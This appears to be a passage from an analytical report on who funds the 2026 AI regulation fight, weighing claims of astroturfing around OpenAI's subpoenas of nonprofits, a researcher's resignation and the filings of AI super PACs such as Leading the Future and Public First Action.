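OpenAI sent the subpoenas to find hidden donors. Musk had sued to stop the company from converting to a for-profit business, and OpenAI suspected that he was also behind some of the nonprofits opposing the conversion. Its executives also suspected Moskovitz and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, according to *Why OpenAI Is Subpoenaing AI Nonprofits*.

The seven known recipients of OpenAI's subpoenas were the Midas Project, Encode, the Future of Life Institute, Ekō, the San Francisco Foundation, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that many of the subpoenas asked for every funder a group had ever had and all its documents about OpenAI's restructuring. Johnston's also asked when each donor had given and how much. "I didn't mind if they asked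 if we were funded by Musk," he said.

Some of OpenAI's demands went well beyond funding. It asked Encode for its communications about SB 53, the California AI safety law, which Encode had worked on. It reportedly asked Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology about SB 1047 and another bill that might have blocked the company's conversion. OpenAI needed only a list of donors to answer its question about Musk, but correspondence about state legislation would also have shown it how its opponents lobbied.

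Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit opposing OpenAI's restructuring. He said the other groups had also seemed to oppose it and could in theory have Musk's backing. According to The Decoder, he said that serving subpoenas through a sheriff was standard procedure. He also said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 but had only sent comments on harmonising it with other standards.

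Founders of the nonprofits denied taking the billionaires' money. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said that the documents OpenAI had subpoenaed about Musk and Meta did not exist, according to Gizmodo. The suspicion had some historical basis in the case of the Future of Life Institute, to which Musk had openly given $10 million in 2015. Moskovitz's support for AI safety was also public.

In August 2025, a judge who had allowed OpenAI to seek evidence on Musk's plans for the company said the court was reconsidering after seeing "the scope of the discovery" OpenAI was attempting. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that it was "really hard" to see how Musk's funding of nonprofits would bear on the lawsuit. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's mission alignment team, wrote that "this doesn't seem great".

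Kwon's public case rested on the groups' opposition to OpenAI and on one legal brief, and he cited no payment. Opposition to the same company is poor evidence of a common funder. The search for a common funder also did some harm. Johnston said that every insurer he approached afterwards refused to cover the Midas Project, at least one of them because of the dispute.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

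On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic because AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Within weeks the thread had 173 million views. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* that he left two months before his equity vested. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

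A week later the AI researcher Ben Goertzel argued that the resignation was part of "a well orchestrated media manipulation strategy". *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) offers three main pieces of evidence. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that had reportedly taken money from two effective altruist funds. In 2022 he received a $20,159 scholarship from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, according to the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that tracks nonprofits. 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers organisation, has for years advised people to take jobs at AI companies and change them from within.

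If these facts are right, Coxon was worried about AI before he joined the industry, which corrects the popular story of an ordinary programmer who became frightened by his own work. People who read his thread would have benefited from knowing this. But Goertzel calls the scholarship figure "online gossip" and accepts that Coxon's fears seem "heartfelt", and Coxon announced his resignation under his own name. A scholarship from four years earlier doesn't show that anyone orchestrated the announcement. Showing that would require a message, a draft or a witness connecting it to a planner. Coxon's history also counts against the idea that donors bought his opinion, because he seems to have held it before he had anything to offer them.

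In October, Wang (2026) made a wider claim in The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* alleges a "premeditated effort" that used three events: the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed on 21 July; an open letter a week later in which AI company employees asked the government to help pace AI development; and Coxon's resignation.

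Wang's most useful evidence concerns the letter, which received "organizational support" from two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode. Page Hedley of Guidelight had been active on the Effective Altruism Forum since 2015 and had worked for a grantmaker that received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund. His colleague Steven Adler had worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, whose founder Wang describes as an effective altruist. But that institute exists to promote technological progress, so Adler's work there fits poorly with the idea of a plot to slow technology down.

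Experienced organisers helped with the letter, but they disclosed this themselves, and Wang quotes their acknowledgment. The signatories, 1,300 by Wang's count, worked for the companies they wanted the government to slow down. "Premeditated" also fits poorly with the break-in, which was OpenAI's own security failure. Advocates who respond quickly to an event through existing contacts are doing what every lobby tries to do.

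By then the Trump administration had taken up the theme. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" and that its under secretary for research, Emil Michael, called the movement's ideology "dangerous". A White House memo accused the movement of preferring to save "shrimp over families". These attacks concern what effective altruists believe, not whether anyone faked support for regulation. A Politico poll from the same month found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Advocates' publicity, including Coxon's thread, may have helped raise that number, but a movement of this size could hardly have created so much concern on its own.

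### The charge turned back on the accusers

Johnston thought the backlash itself looked organised. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), he used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts promoting the attacks. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left" and criticising METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. All nine had circulated for a long time, and all spiked straight after Coxon's resignation.

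The loudest accounts included those of people connected to the White House, Andreessen Horowitz, Leading the Future and two other groups that oppose AI regulation. Johnston concluded that an overlapping network of industry and political accounts had largely generated and amplified the backlash. He also found that commentators with no known industry ties posted heavily, including a few on the left who dismiss fears about AI as industry hype.

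The study is good evidence that people with a stake in the outcome were prominent in the backlash, but weak evidence that they coordinated. Searching for attacks and then picking out the accounts that made them will always produce a set of attackers. Johnston did not run the same search for praise of Coxon, which presumably came from a similar web of connected accounts. The simultaneous spikes also have an obvious innocent explanation, since everyone was reacting to the same major news story. Johnston is also a party to the dispute. He acknowledges that many well-funded groups are promoting warnings about AI risk, and says that the accusation "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets".

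That is about right on the published evidence, though it doesn't help either side much. Wang and Goertzel inferred a plan from timing and personal ties, and Johnston does much the same in his tweet study. Most of the accounts he names also belong to people and organisations that were open about their position. When Sacks attacks AI safety groups on his own podcast, he is lobbying openly.

Johnston had stronger evidence in January, when he examined posts against the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China. *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (Johnston, 2026) found suspicious similarities between the posts of more than a dozen conservative influencers, including Laura Loomer and Brad Parscale. People reacting independently to the news may well reach the same opinion, but they are much less likely to make the same points in the same way. Still, matching posts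 suggest only that a common script exists. Showing who wrote it, and whether anyone paid for it, would require a contract or an invoice.

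## What election and lobbying filings show

Federal election filings give the clearest view of who paid for the AI fight in the 2026 midterms, but they make it easy to count the same dollar several times. A donor gives to a super PAC, which passes the money to a second super PAC, which buys an advertisement, and each step appears in a filing. White warns readers of *Tech Influence Watch*, a public tracker of crypto and AI money in elections, not to add its totals for contributions, PAC receipts and spending, because they show the same money at three stages.

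AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to tracker figures in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), by the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog that wants tighter campaign finance law, counts over $180 million that AI companies and their leaders gave to super PACs and dark money groups, whether or not those groups had spent it. It also treats Anthropic as part of an effort to elect sympathetic candidates, although Anthropic has barred the use of its gifts for that purpose.

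Post-election reports were due on 3 December and cover 15 October to 23 November, as shown in the *FEC Form 3X* (2026) filed by MAGA Inc., President Trump's super PAC. The published totals for the AI networks predate these reports, so the figures for the last weeks of the campaign may still change.

### Leading the Future's donors

Most of Leading the Future's money came from one venture capital firm, its two founders and a married couple. Campaign Legal Center (2026) listed the donors in a complaint to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), using filings available in late April. The complaint lists $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz and $25 million from each of its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each, and the AI company Perplexity gave $100,000.

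Leading the Future passes most of its money to other groups. It had paid out about $52 million by the end of October, according to *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), an investigation for the research group Bellingcat. Of that, $20 million went to Think Big, which backs Democrats, and $20 million to American Mission, which backs Republicans. Both groups also had smaller donors, including the investor Ron Conway, who gave Think Big $500,000, and a company apparently controlled by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, which gave American Mission $250,000.

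These numbers are inconsistent. A committee that took in $125 million and paid out $52 million should have about $73 million left, but the whole network reported only $34 million in cash in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept. Stan reports that it finished the election with just over $20 million.

Double counting would explain the gap. Under federal rules, a donation from a company taxed as a partnership counts as coming from both the company and its partners. The $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz and the $25 million from each founder may therefore be the same $50 million. Receipts would then be about $75 million, leaving $23 million after the payments. The network has claimed to have raised $125 million, but that figure could include pledges or money for its nonprofit, Build American AI. Only the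 itemised filings can show whether the donations were counted twice.

### Does it speak for OpenAI?

Critics often treat Leading the Future as OpenAI's political arm, which OpenAI denies. A spokesperson told WIRED that the company had no corporate affiliation with the network and had "not provided funding or any other support to them". In June 2026, OpenAI added that the Brockmans had donated in a personal capacity and that no outside political group represented its views.

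Obsolete collects the evidence on the other side. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, had early conversations with Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs about shaping industry-friendly policies. WIRED reported that Lehane helped set up the network, though he says he is not involved in running it and has given it no feedback since it launched. Brockman told WIRED that his political donations served OpenAI's mission, which is an unusual way to describe purely personal giving. In June, Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, referred to OpenAI as a funder in a text message to a Transformer reporter.

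Leamer's message is the most direct evidence, but he may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman. OpenAI denied it again when Transformer asked. OpenAI doesn't appear among the super PAC's main donors, but the filings wouldn't show a gift to Build American AI, so they can't resolve this.

Calling the Leading the Future network "OpenAI's super PAC" overstates the company's share in it. Andreessen Horowitz and its founders supplied between two-thirds and four-fifths of the money, depending on the count. Some OpenAI employees also say the network and the company's own policy team disagree on certain issues. Still, OpenAI's president is one of the largest donors, and its policy chief helped create the network. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, says congressional offices routinely describe the network's goals as what "OpenAI wants". Lawmakers have good reason to think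 the network reflects the wishes of OpenAI's leaders, even if it doesn't take instructions from them.

### Public First Action and Anthropic

The rival network is harder to trace because a 501(c)(4) heads it. Public First Action said on 30 June that it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given $20 million by then. The other $60 million or so came from undisclosed donors, and outsiders cannot check the total against any public filing. Brad Carson, who co-leads the group, has said its donors include employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

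An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had barred the use of its first $20 million gift in federal elections, Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reported. Many people had misunderstood the gift, and Bloomberg Government's headline, *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026), had earlier presented it as money for candidates. In July, Anthropic (2026) announced a second $20 million gift and said that neither gift could be used to influence any candidate's election, whether federal, state or local.

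This condition makes a real difference only if Public First Action would not otherwise have done the public education that Anthropic pays for. If it would have done that work anyway, it can now spend more of its other donors' money on elections. Nobody outside the group can tell whether it would have without seeing its budget. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own money to the network's election efforts, according to the Intercept investigation *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

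Koltai traced $24.3 million from Public First Action to its three super PACs. Jobs and Democracy, which backs Democrats, received $15.4 million; Defending Our Values, which backs Republicans, received $7.9 million; and the bipartisan Public First PAC received $1 million. Public First PAC then passed $4.3 million to the other two, including money it had raised elsewhere. Adding up the three committees' receipts would count that $4.3 million twice.

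In July, Public First Action launched a $15 million project that *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes as an effort to win Republicans over to AI safeguards. The $15 million is planned spending, and it may come from money the group had already counted as raised.

### The Bores primary

The two networks' biggest contest was the June 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on advanced AI. Leading the Future had spent over $2.4 million on ads attacking him by the start of May. By the end of the race, it had spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First had spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan. Those figures add up to about $23.1 million, compared with Sledge's total of $21.3 million. The difference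 may come from the dates or committees each tally covers.

Bores came second to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future helped defeat one of the legislators best known for writing an AI law, which may discourage others from writing one. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result doesn't show that voters rejected regulation. It also doesn't show that money decided the race, since Bores's side spent nearly twice as much and lost. Bores told Sledge that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

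The money on Bores's side was probably harder to trace. Voters could follow most of Think Big's money back to Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans, but if they looked up Jobs and Democracy, they would mainly have found Public First Action, with no names behind it.

Both networks spent far less after the primaries. By Sledge's count, they spent $50.7 million on the primaries, and only 5% of their direct spending went to competitive general election races. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline", defeated her.

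The rows below follow the money through successive stages, so they can't be added together.

| Stage | Leading the Future | Public First Action | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money received | $125.1 million listed by April 2026, or about $75 million if the Andreessen Horowitz entries overlap | Over $80 million claimed by 30 June 2026, then $20 million more from Anthropic | Campaign Legal Center; Axios; Anthropic |
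| Passed to its main super PACs by the end of October | $40 million | $24.3 million | Koltai |
| Spent on the Bores primary | Over $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him | Stan |
| Spent on general election races by 26 October | $7.4 million | $1.1 million | Bot Mutiny |

### Advertisements that don't mention AI

Koltai examined more than 300 online video ad campaigns for and against candidates and found that the AI networks' ads often didn't mention AI. Leading the Future funded both Think Big, which promoted the Utah Democrat Ben McAdams as someone who had "fought back against MAGA", and American Mission, which called the Texas Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". Public First Action's super PACs also took opposite positions on Trump in their Texas ads for the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and the Democrat Colin Allred.

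The networks had a good reason to avoid the subject. In a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate they knew was backed by an AI super PAC. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that wants tougher regulation, commissioned the poll, so the exact share is somewhat suspect. But voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on election night, according to Stan.

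It is fair to complain that ads like these hide the sponsor's motive. A Democrat who liked McAdams for opposing MAGA could not tell from the ad that its funders cared about AI rules and were paying for pro-MAGA ads elsewhere. But a hidden motive doesn't by itself make a super PAC with named donors astroturf. Its ads have to state which committee paid for them, its filings show who funds the committee, and praising a candidate's record doesn't involve pretending that a crowd of citizens made the ad. This defense is weaker for Public First Action's committees, whose main funder has secret donors, but that is a problem of dark money rather than astroturfing.

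Super PACs come closer to faking public support when they describe their results. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, examines Fairshake, the crypto super PAC that Leading the Future modelled itself on. After 2024, Fairshake cited its 91% win rate as proof that voters had been "clear". In 2026 it claimed a rate of about 92%, but White found that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites and only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent most of its general election money on safe seats. A high win rate in such seats is very weak evidence of what voters think of AI, especially if the ads never mentioned it.

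### The Delaware companies

Filings should also show who receives a super PAC's money. According to Campaign Legal Center's complaint of 5 May 2026, Think Big sent 96.8% of its disbursements through one little-known company, Lantern Production Consultants, and American Mission sent about 94% of its own through another, Summit Ridge Media Group. These payments totaled more than $10.5 million.

Both companies were registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025. Both list Nevada mail centres as their addresses, and neither has a website. Campaign Legal Center found no clients for them outside the Leading the Future network. The super PACs nonetheless reported paying them for polling, television advertising, text messages and bank fees, among other things. The complaint argues that the companies only pass money to the firms that do the work, and that the super PACs should have named those firms.

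The law is less clear than the complaint suggests. In a 1983 opinion, the FEC told Walter Mondale's presidential campaign that it didn't have to list its media company's subcontractors. That company was separate from the campaign, negotiated with it at arm's length and expected to have other clients. On the public evidence, Lantern and Summit Ridge seem to fit all three conditions poorly. The FEC has also acted against committees that used a vendor to hide a payment. In one case, the Senate candidate Woody Jenkins paid through his media company to conceal his use of a firm connected to the white supremacist David Duke.

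But in 2022 three FEC commissioners voted to dismiss a similar complaint against another committee. They argued that a committee must name the final recipient only if the company in between is a mere conduit. Under that reading, Campaign Legal Center would need to show that Lantern and Summit Ridge do no real work, and their mailing addresses don't prove that. Leading the Future has told WIRED that its tactics are legal, and it didn't answer The Intercept's questions. As of late October the FEC lacked the quorum to act on the complaint.

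The sums have grown since May. Bot Mutiny cites later figures from The Intercept of $17.4 million through Summit Ridge and $21.3 million through Lantern. The Lantern figure is slightly more than the $20.5 million that Think Big is known to have received from Leading the Future and Conway. Think Big may have had other income, or one of the numbers may be wrong.

This arrangement hides the contractors but not the donors, so it doesn't make the super PACs front groups, though it does make other accusations harder to check. When an AI-written news site attacked safety advocates, Leading the Future blamed an unnamed vendor. That vendor may have worked only for Build American AI, which doesn't file the same reports. But if the super PACs listed the firms they pay, reporters could at least look for overlaps.

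### Meta and state elections

Meta built its own network for state politics. It launched Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, whose first four initials spell "META", and the American Technology Excellence Project, which covers other states. It later added Forge the Future Project for Republicans and Making Our Tomorrow for Democrats, whose early spending was in Texas and Illinois. By February 2026 the four committees had an initial budget of $65 million, comparable to what the two federal networks together spent on congressional primaries.

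A budget isn't the same as spending, and the $79 million total for House and Senate seats doesn't include races for state office. Voters couldn't tell from three of the four names that Meta is involved, but Meta's role as funder is public. Like Think Big, these committees have bland names and a sponsor with a stake in the outcome, but they don't pretend to be a citizens' movement.

Meta isn't alone in this. Chenoweth (2026) reports in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* that super PACs on both sides of the regulation debate have put money into state contests. For example, Leading the Future funded a Florida committee that supported Byron Donalds for governor. Because that committee files with the state, a search of federal records alone would miss its spending.

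### What lobbying totals can and can't show

Meta reported spending about $24.4 million on federal lobbying in 2024, compared with $1.76 million for OpenAI and $720,000 for Anthropic. In 2025 Meta's total rose to about $26 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic each reported about $3 million. The two networks spent more than three times as much on the Bores primary as OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on federal lobbying in 2025.

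A lobbying report gives one sum for all the issues a company worked on, so Meta's total includes lobbying on privacy, competition and children's safety online as well as AI. Andreessen Horowitz's total also includes crypto. The totals for OpenAI and Anthropic are easier to interpret because AI is their whole business, but they still combine safety rules with subjects such as chip exports, energy and government contracts. The forms also don't require a company to say whether it supports or opposes a bill.

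When a company hires an outside lobbying firm, the firm reports the fee as income and the company includes it in its own expenses, so adding the two figures counts the fee twice.

Federal lobbying reports leave out grants to think tanks, the salaries of donor-funded fellows and most appeals to the public. An employee, even a chief executive who meets senators, doesn't have to register as a lobbyist if they spend less than a fifth of their working time lobbying for a client. Charities that work on AI safety also face tax limits on lobbying, so some have a separate 501(c)(4) for it. Someone who looks up only the better-known charity can therefore underestimate what a safety organisation and its affiliates spend.

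California's fuller reports don't show how much was spent on the SB 1047 fight either, because they don't divide an organisation's payments by bill. A company that lobbied on SB 1047 and thirty other bills would have reported one combined total, regardless of how much of it went to SB 1047.
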